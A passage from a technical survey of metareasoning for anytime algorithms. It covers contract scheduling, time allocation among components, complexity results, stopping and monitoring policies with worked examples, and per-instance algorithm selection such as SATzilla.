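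If the growth factor ever stays level or rises, then *g*ₖ₋₁ is no larger than *g*ₖ. Replacing *g*ₖ₋₁ with *g*ₖ cannot reduce the right-hand side, so the inequality still holds. Writing *g* for *g*ₖ, it rearranges to *r* ≥ *g*² / (*g* − 1). If the growth factor instead falls after every run, it approaches a limit that satisfies the same inequality. Since *g*² − 4*g* + 4 equals (*g* − 2)², which is never negative, *g*² / (*g* − 1) is at least 4 for every *g* above 1, and so *r* is at least 4.

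More processors reduce the penalty. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the best possible ratio with *m* processors is

(*m* + 1)^((*m*+1)/*m*) / *m*

This is 4 for one processor, about 2.6 for two and about 1.4 for ten. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* extends the analysis to an agent with several problems to solve on several processors.

The factor of four also assumes that the agent knows nothing about when it will be interrupted. A hospital system may know that a surgeon will probably consult it just before a scheduled operation. Angelopoulos and Kamali showed that an agent with such a forecast can adjust the doubling schedule so that a run ends exactly at the predicted time. The ratio then falls to 2 if the forecast is correct and is still at most 4 if it is wrong.

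Suppose the agent expects an interruption after 12 seconds. With successive runs limited to 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, its best answer at that moment would come from the four-second run. If it uses limits of 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4 seconds instead, the last run ends exactly at 12 seconds, so the agent has an answer from a 6.4-second run. But if the interruption came slightly early, the agent would have to fall back on the 3.2-second run. To guard against this, it can use limits of 0.72, 1.44, 2.88 and 5.76 seconds. The final run is then slightly shorter, but it ends after 10.8 seconds, in time for an interruption up to 10 percent early.

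An agent that trusts its forecast can accept a worse guarantee for a better expected result. If each run is three times as long as the last and one ends at the predicted time, the ratio is 1.5 when the forecast is correct but can reach 4.5 when it is wrong. Angelopoulos and Kamali proved that no schedule can improve either figure without worsening the other. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to forecasts that give a probability distribution or several possible times.

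### Dividing time between two algorithms

Many systems pass a problem from one algorithm to another, so the agent must also decide how to divide its time between them. In Zilberstein's repair system, a longer diagnosis is more likely to be right, but it leaves less time to work out the treatment.

Suppose that measured runs give the following probabilities, and that treatment never works after a wrong diagnosis.

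| Time spent | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the diagnosis is right | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Chance that treatment works after a right diagnosis | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The repair succeeds only if the diagnosis is right and the treatment works, so the agent multiplies the two probabilities. With four seconds in total, one second of diagnosis and three of treatment gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Two seconds of each gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and three seconds of diagnosis with one of treatment gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the agent should divide the time equally.

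This calculation uses a conditional performance profile for treatment. The input quality is the probability *q* that the diagnosis is right. After two seconds, for example, the output quality is 0.8*q*.

Repeating the calculation for other totals produces a performance profile for the whole repair system:

| Total time | Diagnosis | Treatment | Chance of a successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 1 s | 1 s | 0.30 |
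| 3 s | 2 s | 1 s | 0.42 |
| 4 s | 2 s | 2 s | 0.56 |
| 5 s | 3 s | 2 s | 0.64 |
| 6 s | 3 s | 3 s | 0.72 |

The agent can now choose the total time as in the van example. If a successful repair is worth 100 points and each second subtracts 10, the five totals have utilities of 10, 12, 16, 14 and 12, so the agent should take four seconds.

Returns diminish for the diagnosis and for the treatment, but not for the system as a whole. The third second adds 0.12 to the chance of success, while the fourth adds 0.14. If each second subtracts 12.5 points, the net score is 5 points after two seconds, 4.5 after three and 6 after four. An agent that looked only one second ahead would stop after two seconds and miss the higher score at four. Combining algorithms that each have diminishing returns can therefore make the one-step rule fail.

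With smooth curves, the agent can calculate the division directly. Zilberstein considers two algorithms whose qualities after *t* seconds are 1 − *e*^(−*λ*₁*t*) and 1 − *e*^(−*λ*₂*t*), and assumes that the quality of the final output is the sum of the two. The best division of a total time *t* gives the first algorithm

*x* = (ln *λ*₁ − ln *λ*₂ + *λ*₂*t*) / (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂)

seconds and the second algorithm the rest. At this division, an extra moment would add as much quality in one algorithm as in the other. If *λ*₁ is 1, *λ*₂ is 2 and the total is four seconds, the first algorithm should get about 2.4 seconds. It improves more slowly, so it still has more to gain after the other has nearly levelled off.

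### Compiling larger systems

Zilberstein calls the general version of this procedure compilation. A compiler takes the conditional profiles of all the components and calculates the best way to divide each possible total time among them, which gives a profile for the complete system. It then adds instructions that give each component its share of the time. Programmers can therefore write the components without knowing what deadlines the system will face. One of his examples is a speech recogniser that classifies the speaker by gender and accent, suggests possible utterances, and then checks which make linguistic sense.

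Trying every division soon becomes impractical. There are 92,378 ways to divide 20 seconds among a chain of ten components if each gets a positive whole number of seconds. Zilberstein proved that the general problem is NP-complete in the strong sense. "NP-complete" means that the problem is NP-hard and a computer can quickly check any proposed solution. "In the strong sense" means that the problem stays hard even when all the numbers in it are small.

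His alternative is local compilation, which combines each component only with those that feed directly into it. In the chain of ten, the compiler would merge the first two components into one profile, merge that with the third, and so on. Each of the nine merges compares at most 190 divisions, for a total of at most 1,710. The work grows in proportion to the size of the program. Zilberstein proved that the result is still the best possible if three conditions hold: no component's output goes to more than one place, better inputs always lead to better outputs, and the number of inputs to each component is limited.

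The condition that no two components share an input is the most restrictive. Suppose a robot cleans up a camera image, then passes it to one program that finds obstacles and another that reads signs. Time spent cleaning the image helps both programs. A compiler that handled the programs separately would choose a cleaning time for each and count the cleaning twice. Zilberstein developed approximate methods for such systems, but they don't guarantee the best division of time.

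Compilation also introduces an error if it uses only average qualities. Suppose half of all diagnoses are perfect and half are useless, so their average quality is 0.5. Treatment may then perform quite differently than if every diagnosis had a quality of 0.5. Using the average is safe only where output quality rises in proportion to input quality, as it does in the repair example.

Zilberstein tested compilation on a simulated mobile robot with two components. A vision program classified each position around the robot as free or blocked, and its quality was the probability of doing so correctly. A planner then produced a rough path to the goal and refined it one segment at a time. The planner's conditional profile showed the expected path quality after each planning time, for several qualities of vision. The robot used the compiled profile and its utility function to divide time between vision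 and planning. The planner found paths about 10 percent longer than the shortest in roughly 30 percent of the time that a standard search took to finish. This result covers only the planner and doesn't measure how much the robot gained by dividing its time well.

### How hard the general problem is

Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* shows that deciding how to divide time among problems can be NP-complete even for an agent that knows its profiles perfectly. It describes a newspaper company that receives orders at midnight and must plan delivery routes in three cities by 5 a.m. The company has a standard set of routes for each city and knows exactly how much it would save by spending any given time on improving them. The most it can save in five hours is 2.5 units, by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours,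 it should spend all its time on the third city, which saves 4 units, so it can't find the best six-hour plan by adding an hour to the five-hour plan.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove the general result by comparing the task with the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit, without splitting any item. Allocating time can be NP-complete in the same way when an algorithm must prepare before it makes progress.

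Suppose problem *i* needs *c*ᵢ steps of preparation, after which each step gains one point, up to a maximum of *v*ᵢ. The agent has *C* + *V* steps and wants *V* points. It needs *V* steps to earn the points, which leaves *C* for preparation. It must therefore find a set of problems that need at most *C* steps of preparation and offer at least *V* points in total. This is the knapsack problem, with preparation as the weight and points as the value.

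The proof establishes only weak NP-completeness, which does not rule out methods that are fast unless the numbers are very large. An agent that stores its profiles as tables can use one such method, which merges the profiles two at a time, as in local compilation, and keeps the best division of each total amount of time. For ten problems and 100 time steps, this takes fewer than 50,000 additions. The hardness therefore matters most when the time limit covers very many steps and a few line segments describe each profile.

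Conitzer and Sandholm found stronger results for agents that must respond to what they learn along the way. In one problem, an agent must choose an action and can first spend time evaluating the options. Their example is a robot that can dig for gold, silver or copper, or not dig at all. Gold is worth 5 but has a one in eight chance of being present. Silver is worth 3 and copper 2, each with a one in two chance, and not digging is worth 1. Testing for silver takes three units of time, and testing for gold or for copper takes two.

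With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, only gold could be better, so it should test for gold next. If it finds no silver, it should test for copper. In general, deciding which option to evaluate first is NP-hard, even when the agent can evaluate each option in a single step and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

In another problem, the agent chooses tests to identify the state of the world. A robot stands at the edge of a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It can climb down a staircase for 2 points or jump a hole for 1, but a mistake would destroy it, so it walks away with 0 points unless it is certain. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because a positive answer proves that the gap is a staircase. If it has time for two, it should first drop a small object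 and listen for it to land, which gives an expected utility of 5/12. A robot that looked only one step ahead would check for a building first, which gives 1/3, as does starting with any other test.

This problem is NP-hard even when each state of the world allows only one answer to each test. When a state allows several answers, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. Computer scientists believe that the hardest of these problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

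| What the agent must decide | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How to divide time among separate problems with perfectly known profiles | NP-complete (weakly) | Conitzer and Sandholm |
| How to divide time among connected components, in general | NP-complete (strongly) | Zilberstein |
| Which option to evaluate first | NP-hard | Conitzer and Sandholm |
| Which tests to use, with one possible answer per state | NP-hard | Conitzer and Sandholm |
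| Which tests to use, in general | PSPACE-hard | Conitzer and Sandholm |

### Special cases and approximations

If NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, as most computer scientists assume, these results rule out a method that is both fast and optimal on every problem. An agent can still look for a method that is fast on its own problems, or accept a division of time that is nearly optimal. Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't intend the results as an argument against metareasoning.

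When each profile has diminishing returns throughout, an agent can easily divide its time among separate problems by giving each second to whichever problem would gain the most from it. Suppose that successive seconds add 30, 20 and 10 points on one problem, and 25, 15 and 5 on another. An agent with three seconds gains 30, 25 and 20 points, for a total of 75. No other division does better, because the largest gains on each problem come first.

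A third problem might gain nothing in the first two seconds and 90 points in the third. The agent should spend all three seconds on it, but an agent following the same rule would never start it. Conitzer and Sandholm argue that real profiles often have such flat stretches. Many algorithms prepare for some time before making any progress. A route planner may also get stuck when exchanging two legs no longer shortens the route, then start improving it again by exchanging three.

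The agent's designers can also do much of the calculation before the agent starts work. A compiler may take hours to find the best divisions of time for a robot, but the robot then only has to look them up. This works well for the repair system, which has one division for each total time, but less well for choosing tests, because the best next test depends on all the earlier answers and the number of possible combinations of answers grows quickly.

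An agent can instead learn an approximate rule. *Learning to select computations* (2017) starts from two quantities that are relatively easy to calculate, the benefit of doing one more computation and then stopping, and the benefit of perfect information. If decisions improve on average with more computation, the benefit of the best sequence of computations lies between the two. In the bridge example, these limits are 0 and 2. The true benefit of checking the first bridge is 1.75 points, before the deduction for that check but after allowing for a possible deduction for checking the second. The method uses such limits to make a nearly optimal policy easier to learn, so the agent can recognise the value of a first step that would be useless on its own.

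Conitzer and Sandholm also suggest that an agent could reason about how much effort to put into metareasoning. Doing so would bring back the regress Horvitz described.

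## Checking progress and revising the prediction during a run

A time limit set in advance depends only on how an algorithm usually behaves. Once a run has started, the agent can also look at the answer so far, which may be much better or worse than the profile predicted. Hansen and Zilberstein call setting the limit in advance fixed allocation, and they think it works best when there is little uncertainty about how quickly the answer will improve or how urgently it will be needed.

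Suppose the van's utility is again 100*q* − 4*t*. After two seconds of planning, the route scores either 0.70 or 0.80, with equal probability. Two more seconds of planning have a 50% chance of raising either score to 0.90 and otherwise leave it unchanged. The agent can stop after two seconds or after four.

| Score after 2 s | Utility of stopping | Expected utility of continuing to 4 s |
|---|---|---|
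| 0.70 | 62 | 64 |
| 0.80 | 72 | 69 |
| Average | 67 | 66.5 |

The best fixed rule is to stop after two seconds, which averages 67 points. An agent that checks the score and continues only from 0.70 earns 64 points half the time and 72 the other half, averaging 68. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the check itself subtracts less than 1 point.

A check is useful only if its result could change the agent's decision. Here, two more seconds add an average of 10 points of route quality from 0.70 and 5 points from 0.80. The time penalty for those two seconds is 8 points, so the agent should continue from 0.70 and stop at 0.80. If the penalty were 2 points per second, the agent should continue from either score, and if it were 10 points per second, it should stop at either, so the check would be useless in both cases. The check is worth the most, 1.25 points, when the penalty is 3.75 points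 per second.

After the check, the agent still can't be certain which runs will reach 0.90. If it knew, it would continue only those runs and earn 70.5 points on average.

### Working out a stopping policy

The simplest way to use a check is to apply the one-step rule to the current answer. The agent takes the probabilities from its dynamic performance profile and calculates

expected gain = Σ Pr(*q*ⱼ | *q*ᵢ, Δ*t*) × *U*(*q*ⱼ, *t* + Δ*t*) − *U*(*q*ᵢ, *t*)

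The agent continues computing while the gain from another step is positive. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that this rule is optimal if calculating the gain takes negligible time and if, once a step is not worth taking, no later step would be worth taking either.

The second condition fails when an algorithm makes slow progress before a large improvement. Suppose a run scores 0.70 after two seconds and will certainly reach 0.72 after four and 0.90 after six. Stopping at those times is worth 62, 56 and 66 points. The one-step rule stops the run after two seconds because the value is lower at four, so it misses the higher value at six. Horvitz and John Breese had found this pattern in an algorithm that calculates probabilities in a network, where the expected improvement was flat at first and substantial later.

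Hansen and Zilberstein's alternative is to work out a monitoring policy before the run starts. The policy assigns a decision, to stop or to continue, to every combination of current quality and time. Let *V*(*q*, *t*) be the expected utility of a run that has quality *q* at time *t*, if the agent makes the best decisions from then on:

*V*(*q*ᵢ, *t*) = the larger of *U*(*q*ᵢ, *t*) and Σ Pr(*q*ⱼ | *q*ᵢ, Δ*t*) × *V*(*q*ⱼ, *t* + Δ*t*)

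The first quantity is the value of stopping and the second is the value of continuing. The one-step rule replaces the *V* on the right with *U*, so the agent values continuing as if it would stop after the next step. With *V*, the agent also counts what it could gain by continuing after that.

The agent calculates *V* by working backwards from the longest running time allowed, a method called dynamic programming. At that time it has to stop, so *V* equals *U*. In the example, *V* is 66 for a score of 0.90 after six seconds. After four seconds, stopping at a score of 0.72 is worth 56 and continuing is worth 66, so *V* is also 66. After two seconds, stopping is worth 62 and continuing is worth 66, so the agent should continue.

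For *m* quality levels and *n* time steps, the work grows in proportion to *m*²*n*. With 20 of each, this is about 8,000 multiplications, all done before the problem arrives. During the run, the agent only has to look up its current quality and time in a 400-cell table.

If checking takes no time or compute, the policy is optimal as long as the profile is correct and future quality depends only on current quality (the Markov assumption). A long plateau in quality followed by a jump violates this assumption.

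Hansen and Zilberstein also extend the policy to problems whose urgency can change during a run, such as Horvitz's example of a patient whose oxygenation suddenly starts failing. The agent then monitors the state of its environment as well as the quality of its answer, and bases its decision on both.

### Paying for each check

Checking can be expensive, because the agent may have to do a lot of work to score its current answer. Hansen and Zilberstein therefore give each check a cost *C* and let the agent choose when to make one. For each combination of quality and time, the policy now specifies how much longer to run the algorithm, and whether to check at the end of that time or stop without checking. Its value is the largest result, over all possible extra times Δ*t*, of these two expressions:

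- stopping without a check: Σ Pr(*q*ⱼ | *q*ᵢ, Δ*t*) × *U*(*q*ⱼ, *t* + Δ*t*)
- checking and then deciding: Σ Pr(*q*ⱼ | *q*ᵢ, Δ*t*) × *V*(*q*ⱼ, *t* + Δ*t*) − *C*

If each check subtracts half a point, the van's agent has three sensible options at the start. Running for two seconds and stopping yields 67 points, running for four and stopping yields 66.5, and running for two and then checking yields 68 − 0.5 = 67.5. The agent should therefore check after two seconds. If it finds a score of 0.70, it should run for two more seconds and stop without checking again, because it has no decisions left to make.

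The same calculation can produce a policy anywhere between constant checking and no checking. For example, an agent may skip checks early in a run, when it would continue regardless of the result, and then check more often as the likely stopping time approaches.

### When the agent can only estimate quality

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the exact score of its current route. But the score depends on the length of the shortest route, which the agent rarely knows in practice. Hansen and Zilberstein describe similar difficulties with other algorithms. A program that estimates a number can't calculate its error until it converges on the right value, and a planner that has produced only an outline may be unable to predict how much work remains to fill it in. In such cases the agent has to estimate quality from something it can observe, such as the length of the current route or a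 proven limit on the error.

The example shows how reliable such an estimate must be. Suppose a check gives the score as 0.70 or 0.80 and is right with probability *r*, whichever the true score is. After a reading of 0.70, two more seconds add 10*r* + 5(1 − *r*) points on average and the extra time subtracts 8, for a net gain of 5*r* − 3, so the check helps only if *r* is above 0.6. Half of all readings are 0.70, so a check that is right 80 percent of the time adds half a point on average, compared with 1 point for a perfect check.

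Sung, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2021), in *Learning When to Quit*, measured the effect of poor estimates in motion planning, where a program looks for a path to a robot's goal that avoids obstacles. They scored each path on a scale from 0, for the first path the planner found, to 1, for the shortest possible path. To estimate the shortest length, they trained a neural network on overhead images of the robot's surroundings. They compared the network's estimate with the true shortest length and with the straight-line distance from start to goal, which ignores the obstacles. The table shows the average utility of a monitoring policy using each of these three lengths.

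| Surroundings | True shortest length | Neural network | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| II | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| III | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The straight-line estimate was too short by an average of 72 metres in the third case and 79 metres in the second, yet utility fell far more in the second. Sung and colleagues attribute the good result in the third case to the estimate's closeness to the true length, but with errors this similar, average error is evidently a poor predictor of how much utility an estimate will lose.

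### Predicting from the current run

A monitoring policy still needs a profile, which someone has to build from collected runs. Ruml and Do, in *Best-first Utility-guided Search*, object that such stopping policies require extensive training data. Their program instead takes the user's utility function into account as it searches for a path.

Svegliato and colleagues leave the anytime algorithm unchanged and replace the stored profile with a curve fitted to the current run. At each check, the agent records the latest score, fits a curve to all the scores so far, and extends the curve to predict later scores. It stops if no later point on the curve has higher utility than stopping now.

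Suppose the agent fits the curve *q* = *a* − *b*/*t* to the scores that the van's route planner reached after one and two seconds in a measured run, and that the agent can stop only at the times in the original table. In run A, the scores were 0.50 and 0.70, so *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.40. The curve correctly predicts a score of 0.80 after four seconds, so the agent continues, expecting its utility to rise from 62 to 64.

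Run C scored 0.70 and then 0.80, and its curve predicts 0.85 after four seconds. At that score, continuing would be worth 69 points, while stopping now is worth 72, so the agent stops. In fact, the run would have reached 0.90, which is worth 74. Runs B and E had identical scores for the first two seconds, so no curve based on those scores alone could have distinguished them, but B then rose to 0.90 and E only to 0.80.

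Svegliato and colleagues used a more flexible curve,

*q* = *θ*₁ arctan(*t* + *θ*₂) + *θ*₃,

which rises and levels off. They fitted the three *θ* values again at every check, about ten times a second. They tested the method on tours of 50 to 90 stops, factory schedules, the assignment of facilities to sites, and paths for a simulated robot, where they used a logarithmic curve. The baseline was Hansen and Zilberstein's monitoring policy with a stored profile. For the tours they measured how much utility each method lost compared with the best possible stopping time. For the other problems they reported average utility, so higher is better.

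| Problems | Measure | Stored profile | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tours, five sizes | Utility lost | 1.8% to 3.7% | 1.1% to 1.6% |
| Factory schedules, smaller size | Utility | 115.6 | 119.2 |
| Factory schedules, larger size | Utility | 95.6 | 102.6 |
| Facilities, two sizes | Utility | 162.8 on both | 164.8 and 165.6 |
| Robot paths, three maps | Utility | 56.0 to 79.1 | 86.7 to 88.4 |

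The fitted curve did better than the stored profile on every problem, though only slightly on some. On the tours, how far ahead the agent looked made a bigger difference. When it considered only the next step, it lost 14 to 37 percent of the utility with the fitted curve and 34 to 57 percent with the stored profile. The robot's path planner had diminishing returns, so the one-step rule with a fitted curve did nearly as well there as the full comparison.

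The optimal policy is optimal only if the profile describes the current problem correctly, which may explain why it did worse than a simple curve. Svegliato and colleagues suggest that the profile may have been inaccurate because of unrepresentative samples, coarse quality levels or changes in the load on the computer.

The fitted curve is less accurate early in a run, when there are few scores to fit. In the tour experiments, the largest gap between the predicted and actual curves started at just under 21 percent in the worst case and fell below 7 percent by the end. A designer also has to choose a suitable shape for the curve. An arctangent levels off for good, so an agent that fits one to a plateau will predict almost no further improvement, even if a large jump is coming.

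Sung and colleagues found that such jumps are normal in motion planning. In one of their examples, a wall with a wide gap and a narrow gap stands between the robot and its goal. The planner usually finds the long path through the wide gap first. If it later finds the narrow gap, the path suddenly becomes much shorter. Twenty runs on this problem produced very different profiles, because the planner tries movements at random and can find the narrow gap early, late or not at all. They concluded that extrapolating from the current run is infeasible here.

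An agent can also learn from the current run by measuring its own errors. O'Ceallaigh and Ruml's *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* describes a robot that can plan while it moves or stand still to plan further before committing to a direction. As it searches, the robot records how much its estimates of the remaining distance change from one step to the next, and uses the average error to judge how uncertain its current estimates are. It stands still only if it expects more planning to save more time than the delay takes.

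Suppose the robot estimates that the left path will take 20 seconds and the right path 22. If more search is equally likely to revise the estimate for the right path to 16 or to 28, the robot has an even chance of saving 4 seconds by switching to it. The search saves 2 seconds of travel on average, so the robot should stand still to search only if searching takes less than 2 seconds.

O’Ceallaigh and Ruml tested this on small grids designed to be easy to interpret. On a grid with nested dead ends, the robot reached its goal in 970 time steps with the new method, compared with 5,322 for the method they had extended. A standard search that planned the complete route before moving took 166. On a uniform grid, where heading for the goal worked well, the new method took 2,997 steps, while the complete search took 29,578 and spent most of them standing still. With the new method, the robot adjusted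 how much it planned without any earlier runs to learn from. It stood still for 255 steps among the dead ends and for one on the uniform grid.

### Learning when to stop

An agent can also learn from experience when to stop, without first building a model of how quality changes. This idea goes back at least to *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines* (Hansen and Cohen, 1992). The paper used dynamic programming to find the best rule for monitoring a task whose behaviour is known, and showed that an agent could learn the same rule by trial and error if the behaviour is unknown.

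In *A Model-Free Approach to Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms*, Svegliato, Sharma and Zilberstein use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, to decide when to stop an anytime algorithm. At each check, the agent either stops or continues. Continuing gives a reward equal to the change in utility, and stopping gives no reward. In run C of the route planner, the utilities after 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds are 66, 72, 74 and 63, so the rewards for continuing are 6, 2 and −11. The agent gets the most total reward from this run by stopping at four seconds, when utility is highest.

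The agent keeps an estimate *Q* of the total reward it will earn by continuing from each combination of quality and time. In one common method, Q-learning, it updates the estimate after every step:

new *Q* = *Q* + *α* (reward + best value at the next check − *Q*)

The learning rate *α* controls how far one result moves the estimate. Suppose *Q* starts at 0 for a score of 0.80 after two seconds, and *α* is 0.1. If the reward is 2 and the best value at the next check is still 0, the new estimate is 0.2. Over many runs, the estimates also come to include later rewards. The agent continues when *Q* is above 0, the value of stopping. It also makes some choices at random, because if it always stopped at a given score and time, it couldn't learn what it would have gained by continuing.

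Svegliato and colleagues trained the agent on 5,000 problems of each kind and compared it with a monitoring policy based on a profile of 2,000 complete runs. They tried two learning methods and stored the estimates either in a table with a separate entry for each combination of quality and time, or as a smooth function that extends what the agent learns to similar combinations. The results table shows the range of average utility lost across problem sizes or maps, including both learning methods.

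| Problems | Stored profile | Learned, table | Learned, smooth function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tours | 9.0% to 15.3% | 8.6% to 26.4% | 2.3% to 6.8% |
| Factory schedules | 2.5% to 5.5% | 14.4% to 18.3% | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| Facilities | 4.3% to 7.1% | 3.4% to 4.4% | 0.4% to 1.2% |
| Robot paths | 10.6% to 12.0% | 3.6% to 6.7% | 2.3% to 3.4% |

Learning with the smooth function did better than the stored profile in every comparison, but learning with tables did worse on every factory problem and in 11 of the 12 comparisons on tours. Much of the benefit therefore came from sharing experience between similar situations. Smoothing the stored profile in the same way might also have improved it, but the experiments didn't test this. The stored profile also lost far more utility on tours here than in the experiments with fitted curves, so the two sets of results can't show whether learning or curve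 fitting works better.

Sung and colleagues found a simpler way to train a rule when complete runs are available. They worked out from each complete run when it should have stopped, labelled every step before that time "continue" and the rest "stop", and trained neural networks to predict the labels. One was a classifier that received selected facts about the run, including its current quality, how fast it was improving and how long it had stayed the same. The other was a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and can learn which features of the history matter.

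They trained these rules on 4,500 runs from five kinds of surroundings and tested them with three motion planners. Utility was *wq* − (1 − *w*)*t*, with quality and time both on a scale from 0 to 1, so a smaller *w* makes time more expensive. These are the average utilities for RRT*, a widely used planner that builds paths from random movements:

| Stopping rule | *w* = 0.8 | *w* = 0.6 | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0.2 |
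|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best time in hindsight | 0.677 | 0.442 | 0.244 | 0.096 |
| Monitoring policy | 0.663 | 0.414 | 0.168 | 0.031 |
| Classifier | 0.658 | 0.399 | 0.195 | 0.079 |
| Recurrent network | 0.670 | 0.401 | 0.191 | 0.074 |
| Fixed time | 0.575 | 0.341 | 0.176 | 0.072 |
| Fixed quality | 0.634 | 0.337 | 0.010 | −0.283 |

The recurrent network closed about 93 percent of the gap between stopping at the fixed time and stopping at the best time in hindsight when quality mattered most, but less than a tenth when time was penalized most heavily. In the latter case, the monitoring policy did worse than the fixed time. On another planner, Lazy PRM*, the monitoring policy also did worse than the fixed time at the two smaller values of *w*, and the neural networks only matched the fixed time at the smallest value.

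These comparisons probably make the learned rules look slightly better than they are. Sung and colleagues set the fixed time to the average of the best stopping times in the training runs, which may not be the time with the highest average utility. In the van example, the best time in hindsight is two seconds for half the runs and four for the rest, so their method would stop after three. If the improvement comes only at the fourth second, stopping at three scores 63 points instead of 67.

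The paper attributes the monitoring policy's poor results to the size of its model, which used the current quality, the previous quality and the time. With about 30 quality levels and 200 time steps, this gives roughly 90,000 possible situations, each with its own probabilities to estimate from 4,500 runs. More detail would have helped in principle. In a separate test, adding the rate of improvement and the length of the current plateau cut the model's prediction error from 0.22 to 0.03 on a standard measure. But estimating that model took more than a day, compared with 11 seconds for one that used only quality and time.

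### Which method to use

A stored profile works well when an agent solves many similar problems on the same machine and the value of time often changes. If each second of the van's time becomes worth 10 points instead of 4, the agent can use the same profile to calculate a new policy almost immediately. A network trained on hindsight labels would need new labels and retraining, because the best stopping times would have changed.

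Checking can be worse than not checking, however, if the profile is outdated. Suppose the van moves to a new city, where two more seconds of planning improve a route only one time in five instead of one time in two. An agent with the old profile would still continue from 0.70, and would average 58 points from there instead of the 62 it would get by stopping. Its overall average would be 65, two points less than if it always stopped after two seconds.

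For a new algorithm or an unfamiliar type of problem, fitting a curve to the current run is more practical if progress is fairly smooth, because it needs no earlier runs and adapts automatically to a slower computer. If progress comes in jumps, the agent needs experience of similar problems to know that progress may resume after a plateau. A learned rule can use the history of a run without a huge table, but learning it takes thousands of runs, and it may fail when the problems change. When Svegliato and colleagues changed the size of the tours, their reinforcement learner adapted within 1,000 problems, but it made decisions on those problems using a rule that was still wrong.

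A learned rule may also give the agent less information about itself. A classifier can signal when the van's agent should stop, but it doesn't predict how good the route would be after another ten seconds, so the agent couldn't use it to promise a delivery time or to divide a minute between two planners. Q-learning predicts only the utility still to be gained, under the trade-off between quality and time used in training. With a profile or a fitted curve, the agent can predict quality directly and use the prediction for decisions its designers didn't plan for.

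## Predicting competence on a particular problem, and choosing a method or asking for help

The van's performance profile describes a whole class of problems, so before a run starts it gives the same prediction for every set of stops. But an agent often needs to know how well it will do on a particular problem, because it may have several programs to choose from, a run that seems to be stuck, or a person nearby who could take over.

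Much of the research on such predictions concerns the satisfiability problem, or SAT. Given a formula built from true-or-false variables, the task is to decide whether any assignment of values makes the formula true. Engineers use programs called SAT solvers to verify hardware and software. A solver usually has no useful answer until it finishes, so researchers predict how long it will take instead of how good its answer will be.

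### Predicting running time from features

*SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011, first published in 2008) tested seven SAT solvers on thousands of problems, with a limit of 1,200 seconds for each. Among problems that at least one of the seven could solve, March_dl04 solved 85 percent of the randomly generated ones but only 42 percent of the industrial ones. Eureka solved 40 percent of the random problems and 84 percent of the industrial ones. Someone who always used the solver with the best average would do badly on many problems that suited another solver.

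Their program, SATzilla, predicts how long each solver would take on a new problem and runs the fastest. It bases the prediction on features, which are numbers that a program can calculate quickly from the problem itself. For the delivery van, one feature could be the number of stops, *n*. Suppose the van has two planners that each run until they find the shortest route, and that past runs give these predictions of their times in seconds:

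log₁₀ *T*₁ = −2 + 0.1*n*

log₁₀ *T*₂ = 0.5 + 0.03*n*

With 30 stops, the first planner should take about 10 seconds and the second about 25. With 40 stops, the predicted times are 100 and 50 seconds, so the agent should switch to the second planner.

SATzilla used 48 features, including the number of variables and how much progress a simple solver made in one second. It also used products of pairs of features, so that the effect of one could depend on another. For each solver, Xu and colleagues chose the weights *w* that minimise

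Σ (*y*ᵢ − *w* · *φ*ᵢ)² + *δ* Σ *w*ⱼ²

where *y*ᵢ is the logarithm of the solver's time on problem *i* and *φ*ᵢ is the list of that problem's features. The second term, with *δ* set to 0.001, discourages very large weights. This method is called ridge regression. Predicting the logarithm helps because running times can range from milliseconds to weeks, and without it the slowest runs would dominate the fit.

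Xu and colleagues knew only that the unfinished runs would have taken more than 1,200 seconds. They fitted the model, used it to estimate the runs' full lengths, and refitted it with those estimates, repeating the last two steps until the results settled. They did this because recording the runs as 1,200 seconds would have made the solvers look too fast.

When a new problem arrives, SATzilla first runs one or two solvers for a few seconds in case the problem is easy. Five seconds of March_dl04 solved 48 percent of the random problems. SATzilla then calculates the problem's features and runs the solver with the best prediction. If calculating the features takes more than 60 seconds, it runs a fixed backup solver instead.

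The 2007 SAT Competition was an independent test, with more than 30 solvers in each category. SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze. Xu and colleagues then improved it and compared it with the fastest single solver on each kind of problem. The table gives average times and the share of problems solved.

| Problems | Best single solver | SATzilla |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 351 s, 78% | 84 s, 98% |
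| Handmade | 408 s, 72% | 131 s, 96% |
| Industrial | 282 s, 86% | 233 s, 93% |
| All three kinds mixed | 509 s, 63% | 172 s, 93% |

These figures leave out the 28 percent of problems that none of the 19 solvers in the comparison could solve, and count every other failure as 1,200 seconds. SATzilla gained least on the industrial problems, where the best single solver was already good. It also had to use its backup solver on 29 percent of the industrial problems that remained unsolved after the first few seconds, because their features took too long to calculate.

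An alternative is to train a classifier to pick the fastest solver without predicting any running times. Xu and colleagues object that such classifiers usually treat all wrong choices as equally bad. If the fastest solver takes 10 seconds, choosing one that takes 1,000 is a much worse mistake than choosing one that takes 11.

### How accurate the predictions are

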